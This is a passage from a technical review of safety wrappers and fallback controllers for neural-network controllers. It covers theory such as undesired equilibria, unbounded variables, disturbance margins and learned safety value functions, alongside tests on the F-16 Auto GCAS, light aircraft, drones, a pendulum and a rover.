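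Phan and colleagues also tested a pendulum on a cart, with a linear fallback controller and an ellipsoid as its safe set. The fallback controller took over in 28 of 2,000 runs, only one of them in the second half. The network alone proposed an unrecoverable action in 976 of 1,000 tests before retraining and in none afterwards. Its average return was 2.7 times as high after retraining.

The fallback controller for an artificial pancreas was even simpler, since it only turned off the insulin pump. The number of tests with an unrecoverable action fell from all 1,000 to none, and the return nearly tripled. The researchers had deliberately under-trained both networks, which left a lot of room for improvement.

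In each case, the penalty applies to actions that lead to states from which the fallback controller can't recover, even if a better controller could. A weak fallback controller can therefore make the network more cautious, and the caution may remain after a better controller replaces it.

### Unavoidable failures and opponents

Two papers from 2026 apply the theorem to harder situations. A strong push can throw a robot out of the maximal safe set. Outside that set, no safe action exists and a perfect filter is undefined. In *FAITH*, Zhang and colleagues train a neural filter that makes small corrections when a safe action exists and otherwise looks for the action with the least predicted harm. They train the policy with this filter in place. A simulated humanoid that had to keep clear of a protected region while walking reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the unfiltered return.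 When a hard push made it impossible to stay both upright and clear of a person, the robot learned to fall away from the person. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to justify their design but acknowledge that it gives no guarantee for a learned filter that is only approximately right.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the theorem to games between two robots, where one robot's gain is the other's loss. They note that the original result doesn't carry over directly, because each robot's safety and success depend on its opponent. They prove that if both robots train behind perfect filters and reach an equilibrium, neither can do better by switching to another safe policy. In simulated games where two four-legged robots raced to each other's end of a small field, the paper's method had the highest win rate against eight other safe learning methods.

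The guarantee covers only opponents that also stay safe. An opponent that risks a fall or a collision can make moves that the filters rule out, and one of those moves might win the game before either happens.

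## What can still go wrong when the wrapper is proved safe?

A system that is proved never to enter the unsafe set can still fail in other ways. A robot can stay out of that set by standing still forever, or by keeping one quantity within its limits while another grows without bound. The proof also applies to a model of the robot, and the real robot may behave differently.

### Stuck in front of an obstacle

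Suppose a robot can move in any direction across a floor, and its policy drives it straight towards a goal, but a round pillar stands in the way. The wrapper picks the safe velocity closest to the one the policy proposes, so at the pillar's surface it removes the part that points into the pillar and keeps the part along the surface. The remaining part carries the robot around the pillar unless the robot arrives exactly head-on. In that case, the proposed velocity has no part along the surface, so the robot stops there permanently.

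A head-on arrival is unlikely, and a small nudge would free the robot. A wide block with a flat face is much worse, because the velocity along the face carries the robot to the point on the face nearest the goal, where it stops. Every robot that runs into the flat part of the face ends up at that point and returns to it after a small push.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, call such a resting point an *undesired equilibrium*. They proved that if a policy would reach the goal from everywhere without a wrapper, adding the wrapper can create resting points only on the boundary of the safe set. A boundary state is a resting point exactly when the policy pushes the system directly against the wrapper's correction. This condition doesn't depend on how fast the wrapper lets the safety margin shrink, so a designer can't remove a resting point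 by changing that rate.

Mestres and colleagues also showed that a system with two state variables and a bounded unsafe set has 2*l* − 1 resting points, for some positive whole number *l*. At least one therefore always remains, much as a robot with a continuous controller always has somewhere to get stuck in a ring-shaped corridor. Of these points, *l* are saddles, which the system leaves after almost any nudge. The pillar has one resting point, a saddle. The block, if its corners are slightly rounded, has three: a stable one on the face and a saddle at each end of the face.

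A better policy can't always keep the robot from getting stuck. The paper describes an obstacle shape that creates stable resting points for every policy of the kind it studies. Getting past such an obstacle requires something outside that framework, such as a planner or a rule that commits the robot to one side.

A wrapper can also drive a system away from its goal forever. Suppose the robot has to stay to the right of a long wall at *x* = −1, and its policy outputs the velocity (−3*x* − 2*y*, 2*x* + *y*). Without the wall, this policy reaches the goal at (0, 0) from everywhere, along a curved path. At the point (−1, 3) on the wall, the policy outputs (−3, 1). The wrapper removes the −3, which points into the wall, so the robot slides up the wall. The policy's upward velocity on the wall is *y* − 2, so the robot speeds up, and its height above *y* = 2 grows by a factor of 2.7 every second.

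Here the designer can fix this by changing how the wrapper measures which safe velocity is closest. With a suitable measure, each correction pushes the robot down the wall as strongly as away from it. At (−1, 3), the robot then moves with velocity (0, −2) and slides down to *y* = 1.5. From there, the policy takes it to the goal without further corrections. Mestres and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a suitable choice of the wrapper's parameters keeps every path bounded. With two state variables, it can also rule out endless loops, so every path ends at the goal or at a resting point.

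### Variables outside the constraint

A wrapper might keep a pole on a cart within 60° of upright by controlling the force on the cart. A pole leaning 10° to the right stays at that angle if the cart accelerates to the right at 1.7 m/s². The pole stays within its limit, but after ten seconds a cart that started at rest has travelled 87 m and is moving at 17 m/s.

Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, analysed this kind of failure. Their simplest example has three variables and one action *u*:

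- *x*₁ changes at the rate *x*₂.
- *x*₂ changes at the rate *u*.
- *x*₃ changes at the rate 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *ax*₃, where *a* is a fixed number.

The only constraint is that *x*₁ must not fall below zero. In simulation, the policy alone brought all three variables to rest for both *a* = −1 and *a* = 1. The wrapper kept *x*₁ at or above zero in both cases. The system still settled with *a* = −1, but with *a* = 1 the wrapper made *x*₃ grow without limit.

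The wrapper also keeps 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ at or above zero, so that *x*₁ slows down before it reaches zero. Since *x*₁ is never negative, 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ can't be negative either. With *a* = 1, *x*₃ therefore rises at a rate of at least *x*₃, so it grows exponentially if it starts above zero. With *a* = −1, the last term pulls *x*₃ back.

For many starting states, no other wrapper would do better. With *a* = 1, the difference *x*₃ − *x*₁ changes at the rate (*x*₃ − *x*₁) + 4*x*₁. If *x*₃ starts above *x*₁, and *x*₁ never falls below zero, the difference grows exponentially under any controller. The specification is at fault because it puts no limit on *x*₃. If it did, the maximal safe set would exclude these starting states, and the designer would learn that they were unsafe before running the machine. A wrapper whose safe set is bounded in every variable, such as the ellipse of Hobbs and colleagues,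 can't fail this way.

The *minimum-phase condition* of Choi and colleagues describes when the other variables can stay bounded. Roughly, they must be able to settle while the constrained quantity holds steady. In a linear system with one input, they can do this only if they settle by themselves. In a nonlinear system, the controller can sometimes make them settle by varying how much slack it leaves in the constraint.

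Choi and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart-pole with drag. A wrapper that always used the full slack kept the pole within 60° but let the cart drift away. They then designed a controller that chose the pole's lean to stop the drift. It failed when the constraint settings let the lean adjust only slowly, and worked when the adjustment was five times as fast. Meeting the condition therefore shows that some safe controller can keep everything bounded, but a particular policy behind the wrapper may not.

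A second input makes the problem easier. In the three-variable example with *a* = 1, adding an input that acts directly on *x*₃ let the wrapper enforce an extra condition that makes *x*₃ settle. In a cart-pole with a motor at the pole's joint, a similar condition stopped the cart from drifting while the pole moved to its target angle of 55°. The theory assumes inputs of unlimited strength, so a real motor may be too weak to satisfy both conditions.

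### Disturbances and the cost of a margin

Backup barrier functions depend on a simulation of the fallback controller, and a disturbance such as wind makes the real path differ from the simulated one. van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the designer knows an upper bound ξ on the disturbance's strength. The gap between the two paths after τ seconds is then at most

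ξ × (e^(*L*τ) − 1)/*L*

where *L* limits how fast nearby paths can separate under the fallback controller. The wrapper requires the simulated path to stay clear of each constraint by a margin based on this gap, and to end at least as deep inside the starting set *S*₀. It also allows for the worst disturbance during the current step. The designer has to prove that the fallback controller keeps the system in *S*₀ under every allowed disturbance.

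The margin reduces permissiveness, and a longer simulation can make this worse. One of the test systems is a vehicle that must not cross a line and has a maximum acceleration of 1. The fallback controller always pushes away from the line, and *S*₀ contains the states in which the vehicle is on the safe side and not moving towards the line. The test used ξ = 0.08, and *L* is 1 for this system. The vehicle's speed after *T* seconds of simulated braking has to be below zero by at least the gap, which limits its speed towards the line even when it is far away:

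| Simulated time *T* | Largest gap | Highest speed allowed | Highest speed with an exact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.89 | 1.61 | 2.5 |
| 3.5 | 2.57 | 0.93 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4.29 | none | 4 |

With an exact model, simulating for longer can only enlarge the safe set. Here, the set grows until the simulation reaches about 2.5 seconds and then shrinks, and at 4 seconds the vehicle is not allowed to approach the line at all. Most of this loss comes from the general formula rather than the disturbance. A disturbance of 0.08 can add at most 0.08*T* to the speed over *T* seconds, so an exact calculation would still allow a speed of 3.68 with a 4-second simulation.

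The margin also depends on the fallback controller. If the controller pulls nearby paths together, errors stop accumulating. In a second test, a spacecraft had to keep its rotation below 1 radian per second, and its fallback controller slowed the rotation at a rate of *k* times its speed. The gap then never exceeds ξ/*k*, however long the simulation. Under a changing disturbance, the ordinary wrapper broke the rotation limit several times, and the robust one kept within it. A fallback controller that damps motion can therefore be better than one that pushes as hard as possible, even if both are equally simple.

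A machine can also estimate the disturbance while it runs by comparing its measured motion with the model's prediction. In *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) simulate the fallback controller with the current estimate and shrink the margin as the estimate improves. If the disturbance is constant, the estimation error vanishes over time. On the vehicle that must not cross a line, this wrapper stayed safe and allowed higher speeds than the worst-case version. The designer needs limits on both the strength of the disturbance and how quickly it can change.

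With either wrapper, there may be no action that satisfies all the tightened constraints. The wrapper then applies the fallback controller, which remains safe under any disturbance within the assumed bound.

### Sampling, sensing and delay

A wrapper that checks a simulated path only at intervals could miss a violation between two checks. Every moment is within half an interval of a check, so van Wijk and colleagues add a margin equal to the largest change possible in half an interval. For a car moving at up to 20 m/s, with checks every 0.1 seconds, the margin is 1 m.

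The estimator assumes perfect measurements of the state, which real sensors don't provide. The car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. If its speed reading can be 0.5 m/s too low and its distance reading 0.5 m too high, the wrapper has to start braking about 1.8 m earlier. If the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late, the car travels another 4 m before it starts to slow. When the delay is known, the wrapper can predict where the car will be when the brakes respond and run its safety check from there.

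All these margins depend on the designer's bounds. If a gust is stronger than ξ or a sensor fails completely, the proof no longer applies.

### A fallback controller that guarantees arrival

A safety wrapper may leave a robot stuck, so some designers guarantee that it reaches its goal instead. Borquez and colleagues describe *liveness filters*, which ensure that a system reaches a target by a deadline. In one of their examples, a rocket has one second to reach a landing pad. The filter keeps the rocket in the set of states from which it can still reach the pad in the remaining time. Although the rocket has only six state variables, the researchers needed about two hours to train a network that approximates this set.

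Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, present CALF-Wrapper, which needs neither a model nor such a set. It relies on a fallback controller that is known to reach the goal and stay there, though perhaps slowly or wastefully. It also uses the policy's *critic*, a network trained alongside the policy to estimate future reward. At each step, the wrapper chooses a controller as follows:

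1. If the system is in the goal set, the fallback controller acts.
2. Otherwise, the wrapper compares the critic's estimate for the current state with a stored record, which starts as the estimate for the first state. If the new estimate is higher by at least a threshold ν, the policy acts and the estimate becomes the new record.
3. If it isn't, the policy still acts with a probability that shrinks over time. In all other cases, the fallback controller acts.

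The guarantee holds because the policy can act only a finite number of times. If the first estimate is −20, the critic's output can't exceed 0, and ν is 0.05, the record can rise at most 400 times. If the probability in the third step starts at 1 and falls by 1% per step, it allows about 100 further policy actions on average. After the policy's last action, the fallback controller runs alone and takes the system to the goal.

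The basic theorem has two main assumptions. The critic's output must have an upper limit, which the designer can ensure by capping it. The fallback controller must approach the goal set from every state with at least a given probability, such as 99%, and the wrapped system then does so with at least the same probability. A second theorem also limits the expected distance from the goal and the time needed to settle there, but it requires a known rate at which the fallback controller approaches the goal and further conditions on the critic.

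The basic guarantee doesn't require an accurate critic, because even a bad critic's output eventually stops setting new records. When Malaniya and colleagues added random noise to the output, with a spread of up to 200 times ν, the system still reached the goal in every run, but at the highest noise level the reward fell sharply on two of the four tasks.

### Four simulated tasks

The researchers compared the wrapper with the policy alone, the fallback controller alone, and *constrained learning*, which trains a network to earn reward while limiting how often it fails to reach the goal. For well-trained policies, the table gives the average reward over 100 runs and the share of runs that ended in the goal set. The CALF-Wrapper column uses the researchers' recommended setting.

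| Task | Policy | Fallback | CALF-Wrapper | Constrained learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pendulum | −341 (77%) | −373 (100%) | −203 (100%) | −274 (100%) |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | −625 (92%) | −763 (100%) | −481 (100%) | −557 (100%) |
| Steer an underwater vehicle | −539 (100%) | −660 (100%) | −498 (100%) | −577 (100%) |

In the fourth task, a robot could collect treasure on the way to its goal. The wrapped policy always reached the goal and earned 33 on average, compared with −30 for the fallback controller. The policy trained with constrained learning reached the goal in 99% of runs and earned less than the wrapped policy.

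On the three tasks in the table, the wrapped policy earned more reward on average than either the neural policy or the fallback controller alone, although the fallback controller supplied 83% to 85% of the actions. Computing the fallback controller's action and applying the switching rule took at most 0.053 microseconds per step, while the policy networks took 74 to 83 microseconds.

With poorly trained policies, the wrapped system still reached the goal in every run on all four tasks, while constrained learning at a similar stage of training reached it in 0%, 97%, 1% and 79% of runs. But a bad policy can make the fallback controller's job harder. On the underwater task, the wrapped system scored −1889, much worse than the fallback controller alone, which scored −660.

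The guarantee also covers only what happens eventually. With a setting that gave the policy at least about 70% of the steps, the treasure robot was in its goal set at the end of only 6% of runs, even when the policy was well trained. The fallback controller would have brought it there later, but the runs ended first.

These results extend Sha's principle from safety to reaching a goal, since a simple controller can guarantee arrival while a network improves the reward. But this fallback controller must be able to complete the task from every state, whereas a car's safety fallback can just brake. In the terms of Hobbs and colleagues, the fallback that completes the task is a reversionary controller rather than a recovery controller. The approach therefore works only for tasks that some trusted controller can already complete, even if badly.

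CALF-Wrapper doesn't check constraints, so the policy may take the system through an unsafe state on the way to the goal. Malaniya and colleagues leave a combined guarantee of safety and reaching the goal to future work. In principle, one fallback controller could provide both if it keeps the system in a safe set and brings it to the goal from every state in that set. The CALF rule would decide when the policy may act, and a safety wrapper would check each action it proposes. For the cart between two walls, the linear formula −*p* − *v* with the motor's cut-off could serve as this fallback when the goal is the middle of the track, because it keeps the cart safe and brings it to rest there.

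## What have tests on real robots, vehicles and aircraft shown?

US Air Force F-16 fighters have flown since 2014 with a safety wrapper called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed. The policy it guards is a human pilot, and its fallback controller performs only one manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up. Researchers have also put simple fallback controllers on drones, a pendulum and a rover, but have mostly demonstrated them in single runs.

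### One manoeuvre for a fighter aircraft

Auto GCAS is designed to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, usually because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics in which such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft then fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Spoken warnings sounded in the cockpit and the instructor called three times over the radio, but the student couldn't respond. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the student woke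 during the manoeuvre and pulled harder, so the end of the recovery was partly the pilot's work.

The system gets its position from GPS and compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. It starts the recovery at the last instant. Hobbs and colleagues group it with wrappers that simulate their fallback controller during operation instead of computing a safe set in advance.

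A rough calculation shows what such a simulation has to find out. Suppose an aircraft with level wings dives at speed *V* and at an angle γ below the horizontal, then pulls up at *n* times the force of gravity without changing speed. Its path turns upward at the rate *g*(*n* − cos γ)/*V* while it descends at *V* sin γ. Before it levels out, it loses a height of

(*V*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)]

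In a 45° dive at 250 m/s, an aircraft loses 450 m of altitude during the 5g pull-up that Auto GCAS uses, and would lose 870 m in a 3g pull-up. Because the aircraft is descending at 177 m/s, a wrapper limited to 3g would have to take control 2.4 seconds earlier. The stronger manoeuvre therefore leaves the pilot more freedom, just as harder braking does for a driver.

### How early is too early?

In a 10° dive at the same speed, the 5g pull uses only 24 m of height. A wrapper that always acted at 450 m, the height needed for the steep dive, would interrupt the shallow one almost ten seconds early. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that earlier projects had judged whether an intervention was a nuisance by height above the ground, while the designers of Auto GCAS used time.

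To find the right time, pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. Their anxiety ratings afterwards showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The *nuisance budget* is the time between when pilots stop regarding a recovery as a nuisance and the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground. In the two dives above, a one-second budget would correspond to 177 m and 43 m of height. Any errors in the position, the terrain map and the predicted manoeuvre have to fit within the budget.

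The designers ranked doing no harm to the pilot or the aircraft first, not impeding the mission second, and avoiding a collision third. By contrast, a wrapper built on a barrier certificate enforces its constraint whatever the effect on the task. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record. Pilots can override the system or switch it off, and a wrapper that annoys them into switching it off gives no protection.

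Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust in the system depended most on it not raising false alarms. The pilots also liked that the manoeuvre matched their training, and they valued a display on which two arrowheads move towards each other as the system gets closer to acting. Lyons and colleagues warn that the display could tempt pilots to take greater risks near the ground, and that pilots who trust the system too much could misuse it as a combat tool. Similarly, in Hamilton and colleagues' spacecraft simulations, policies trained behind a wrapper came to depend on it.

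### Counting the saves

On 2 December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said that Auto GCAS, which Israel is buying for its F-16s, had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's own description gives the same count but refers to 2020 as in the future, so the figure may be several years old. An undated Air Force Research Laboratory summary, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved.

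Deciding whether an incident counts as a save means judging what would have happened without the system, and experts sometimes disagree. The F-22 fighter's version of the system works differently from the F-16's. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three F-22 incidents, in 2016, 2020 and 2021. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin considers only the 2020 incident a definite save.

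These tallies don't include unnecessary activations, or crashes that happened despite the system, so they can't give failure rates with and without it. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this type. That matches the design target and is probably not a rate measured in service. The saves are still strong evidence that a single fixed manoeuvre can protect a very capable aircraft. The F-35 has carried the system since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more aircraft types.

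The F-16's fallback controller doesn't need to be able to fly the mission, because the pilot gets control back within seconds. A pilot who has woken up or noticed the ground will usually fly away from it, but a neural network would get control back in a state close to the one where it made its mistake, and might repeat it, as the network controlling Zhu and colleagues' eight-car line often did. The F-16's record is therefore better evidence about the recovery than about what happens after the wrapper returns control to a network.

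### When landing looks like a crash

NASA has also adapted ground collision avoidance to light aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues evaluated this version for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025). They built an autopilot to fly the recovery, and the system protected the aircraft in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated conditions.

Calculations using over 3,000 hours of position data that aircraft had broadcast on more than 8,000 real flights showed that the system would have intervened unnecessarily on over 30% of the flights, especially around airports.

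An aircraft about to land approaches the ground on purpose, but its position and speed don't fully show this. The researchers suppressed the system near runways, but the suppression sometimes failed. The system also activated unnecessarily during touch-and-go landings, where the aircraft takes off again immediately, and during practice for emergency landings. An altitude error in the broadcast data triggered at least one more unneeded activation, so the wrapper didn't cause all of them. Hook and colleagues conclude that the protection is very strong but this version needs further tuning.

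How much a fallback affects the task therefore depends on how often the task brings the system close to the unsafe set. A fallback that pulls up barely affects a flight at high altitude, but could make a training flight with repeated landings impossible.

Flight tests alone could not show that such a system meets the standards for airliners, so certification has to rely on analysis of the wrapper as well. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" at a rate of one per billion flight hours. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a single failure. The 98.5% measures how often the system works when an aircraft is already heading for the ground, so it can't be compared directly with that rate.

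### Drones that stop

*Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022) describes a fallback controller that stops a small quadrotor and pushes it away from a boundary if it gets too close. A microcontroller on the drone simulates this stop from the current state with a 13-variable model. It records *h*, the smallest margin by which the simulated drone avoids the boundary and other drones and, at the end, is below 0.1 m/s.

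The wrapper then mixes the two commands instead of switching between them. The pilot's command gets the weight

λ = 1 − e^(−β*h*)

and the fallback controller's command gets the rest, where β is a number the designer chooses. The pilot supplies 95% of the command when β*h* is 3 and 63% when it is 1, and the fallback controller acts alone when the margin reaches zero. Unlike a backup control barrier function, this rule doesn't need to know how each action would change the margin, so the microcontroller could run it 100 times per second. According to Singletary and colleagues, an earlier wrapper with this rule kept a drone inside a virtual fence at over 100 km/h.

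Near a wall, mixing makes the fallback controller keep interfering even when the pilot is flying safely along the wall. Singletary and colleagues therefore allow a short manoeuvre before the stop. The manoeuvre can hold the pilot's current command for a moment, much as gatekeeper simulates the policy first and then the fallback controller. It can also move the drone out of the way, like the lane change that let the car with gentle brakes start its recovery later. The wrapper can always skip the manoeuvre, so the safe set is never smaller than with stopping alone.

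The manoeuvres also help when two drones meet. In a simulation, one drone tried to fly at 3 m/s and the other at 1 m/s in the opposite direction. With only the stopping controller, they could block each other indefinitely. When one evaded and the other carried on, they got past each other. Each drone had to know the other's state and current manoeuvre.

The researchers repeated this encounter with two real quadrotors, and also tested the evasion with just one. Cameras in the room measured the drones' positions. The real drones evaded sideways instead of upwards, so that the airflow from one would disturb the other less. The wrapper worked despite very noisy velocity readings. However, the researchers show individual flights without reporting how many they tried, and don't compare crashes with and without the wrapper.

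The Robotarium is a laboratory where people anywhere can upload code to control a group of small wheeled robots. Checking every program in advance would take the staff too long, so a wrapper prevents collisions while changing each robot's commands as little as possible, as Hobbs and colleagues describe. This is similar to Sha's demonstration in the 1990s, when audience members rewrote the software that balanced a pendulum. The safe set is easy to compute in advance because the wrapper can use a very simple model, in which each robot moves at the commanded velocity.

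### A neural network on a pendulum and a rover

In their 2025 experiments, Nesti and colleagues ran the network and the fallback controller on one chip but in two isolated software environments, so a fault or cyber-attack in the network's environment should not affect the fallback controller. On the pendulum, the monitor also checked whether the network's commands arrived on time. Simulations usually don't model late commands.

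The pendulum has a motor that turns a horizontal arm, with a free-swinging pole at the arm's end. The network has 769 parameters, and the fallback controller is a linear formula with four weights. The monitor combines the two angles and two angular velocities into one number, which is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of an ellipsoid within which the linear controller should be able to recover. The linear controller takes over when the number reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching.

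In the run the paper shows, a strong push disturbed the pole and the network drove it towards instability. The linear controller took over, rebalanced the pole and returned control to the network. The simple controller was better than the network in this situation, and Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that balancing a pendulum doesn't require a network.

Nesti and colleagues' monitor checks the current state rather than the predicted one, so a single bad action could take the pole beyond recovery before the next check. They acknowledge that a guarantee needs the prediction, but they left it out because reading the state, running the network and returning its command took up to 3.98 milliseconds of each 4-millisecond control cycle. They also expected the ellipsoid to be much smaller than the true set of recoverable states. Simulations from points on its edge, with the model's parameters varied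 by 5%, found no failures, which is useful evidence but doesn't prove that the real pendulum is safe.

The rover drove through a laboratory corridor about 20 m long and 2 m wide, with two turns. Its network chose the speed and turning rate from three distances, measured straight ahead and 45° to either side. The fallback controller limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in an outer zone around obstacles and to 1 m/s in a middle zone. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers set the zones by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor.

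| Test | What happened |
|---|---|
| Constant command of nearly 3 m/s towards a wall | The wrapper slowed the rover in stages and stopped it before the wall |
| Normal run, with the network limited to 1 m/s | The rover finished the course without a safety stop |
| Cardboard box thrown in front of the rover | The wrapper ordered a stop within one 0.1-second sensor cycle |
| Simulated attack that doubled the network's commands | The wrapper limited the speed in several places, and the rover finished without a safety stop |

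The side zones were too small to protect the rover at its top speed. Larger zones would have triggered many unnecessary stops in such a narrow corridor, and Nesti and colleagues considered the small ones sufficient because the network couldn't command more than 1 m/s. The simulated attack removed that limit. The rover still finished, but the wrapper's protection on the rover's sides depended on the network's speed limit, even though a wrapper is supposed to work without relying on the network. As with the drones, the paper shows sample runs but doesn't count collisions with and without the wrapper.

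The rover's wrapper resembles the automatic emergency brakes in ordinary cars, which Hobbs and colleagues count as another form of the same idea. They note that a wrapper that can only brake fully can be unpleasant for passengers. The rover stops less abruptly because its wrapper acts in stages, so it has already slowed down by the time it has to stop.

### A few numbers and a known way out

In all these tests, the wrapper has to watch only a few quantities and already has a recovery action that works.

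| Machine | What the wrapper checks | Recovery action | State after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | Clearance between the predicted path and the terrain | Roll level and pull up | Flying clear of the ground |
| Quadrotor | Distance from boundaries and other drones | Slow down, sometimes after evading | Almost stationary |
| Pendulum | One number computed from four state variables | Linear controller | Balanced |
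| Rover | Three distances | Slow down, then stop | Stationary |

The fallback controller can be simple even in complicated surroundings, because sensors and maps that engineers trust reduce those surroundings to a few numbers. The rover's laser scanner returns up to 300,000 points every tenth of a second, but a short program discards the points above the rover's height and reduces the rest to three distances. The safety check doesn't use the camera, because lighting and perspective make its distance estimates less reliable. On the F-16, the terrain map does a similar job.

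The recovery also has to end in a state that is safe to stay in. Hobbs and colleagues say that ground vehicles usually stand still, while aeroplanes that can't stop in the air usually circle. A walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall, so its fallback controller has to choose where to put the raised foot, and the right place depends on how the robot is moving. For their simulated humanoid, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural filter instead of using a fixed manoeuvre.

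A recovery action computed from a simple formula can also be unreliable on a real machine. Cao and colleagues, for example, attributed quadrotor crashes to their linear controller.

A *vision-language-action model* is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", into movements of a robot arm. If sensors measure where the arm and the obstacles are, a barrier function can keep them apart whatever movements the network outputs, and stopping the arm is often a suitable recovery action. But avoiding obstacles doesn't prevent the robot from spilling the cup. A constraint against spilling has to account for how the liquid moves, and a sudden stop could cause a spill.

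Soft objects are harder to describe with a few measurements, and a recovery action is harder to find. The state of a towel includes the position of every fold, and no single distance shows whether a pull is about to tear it. Letting go may be safe for a towel on a table but not for a bag of groceries in the air. If the only sign of danger, such as a seam starting to split, is in the camera image, the wrapper needs a learned model to detect it. A linear fallback controller could still move the gripper back, but any safety guarantee would depend on the model detecting the split in time.

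## Should the wrapper itself be a neural network?

A wrapper built on a linear fallback controller may cover only part of the maximal safe set, and a linear formula can't interpret camera images. A neural network can represent a far more complicated boundary between safe states and those from which failure is unavoidable, and it can learn to recognize danger in an image. But if the wrapper depends on a network, someone has to prove that network safe, and the wrapper was meant to make such a proof unnecessary.

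### The safety value function

Let *h*(*s*) be a safety margin, such as the distance left before a collision, that is negative when the state *s* is unsafe. The *safety value function* *V*(*s*) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts in *s* and the best possible controller takes over. The states where *V* is zero or more form the maximal safe set.

For example, suppose a car is at distance *d* from a wall and moving towards it at speed *v*, with a maximum braking rate of 1. Braking fully keeps it at least *d* − *v*²/2 from the wall. This distance is its value *V*, and *V* ≥ 0 exactly when *v*² ≤ 2*d*, which is the stopping-distance rule.

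*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) gives the equation that *V* satisfies:

*V*(*s*) = min{*h*(*s*), max over all actions of *V*(next state)}

The smallest margin of the whole run is either the current one or the smallest one still to come under the best action.

A wrapper based on *V* predicts the state that the policy's action leads to and accepts the action if *V* is at least zero there. Otherwise, it applies the action that leads to the highest *V*. Suppose the car is 5 units from the wall and moving towards it at a speed of 3, and each step lasts 0.1. Coasting takes it to a distance of 4.7, where *V* is 0.2, so the wrapper allows it. Full acceleration towards the wall raises the speed to 3.1 and leaves a distance of 4.695, where *V* is −0.11, so the wrapper brakes instead. With an exact *V*, this wrapper is the perfect filter that does not reduce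 long-run performance.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the standard way to compute *V*, stores it on a grid of states. The computer starts with *V* = *h* and applies the equation at every grid point until the values stop changing. With 100 points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points, one with six needs a trillion, and one with thirteen needs 10²⁶. Borquez and colleagues considered grids unsuitable even for their six-variable rocket. The designer also has to repeat the calculation whenever an obstacle moves.

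A neural network can store *V* without a grid. DeepReach, a widely used method, trains the network to reduce the equation's error at randomly sampled states, so it needs no examples of correct values. The effort depends on how complicated *V* is rather than directly on the number of variables. High-dimensional systems with complex dynamics remain difficult, according to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026).

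### How far learned value functions reach

Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, first tested a variant of DeepReach on a single car with three state variables, a problem small enough to solve on a grid. The network's safe set overlapped the grid's by 97% to 98%. They then trained a network for three cars that must not collide, with nine state variables in total, and compared it with a standard neural barrier function. The table gives shares of all simulated runs. Each range covers three settings for how fast the wrapper lets the safety margin shrink.

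| Safety function | Accepted the start, but the cars collided | Rejected the start, but the cars stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard neural barrier function | 28.2–30.8% | 1.6–1.8% |
| Learned value function | 0.8–2.2% | 0% |
| Learned value function with an added margin | 0% | 6.8–16.0% |

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns *V* backwards in time. It trains a network on the last part of a run, freezes it, and uses it to train the network for the part before. To find the best action, the method tries the highest and lowest setting of each input in turn and compares the resulting values, since an extreme action is normally the safest one.

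They tested it on a 13-variable quadrotor that has to fly through a gate without exceeding its speed limits. The learned controller succeeded from only 4.82% of randomly drawn starting states, mainly because gravity makes most random starts hopeless. They could certify 3.65% of all states, about three quarters as many, with a failure rate of at most 1%. They could certify no states with the two older learning methods they tried.

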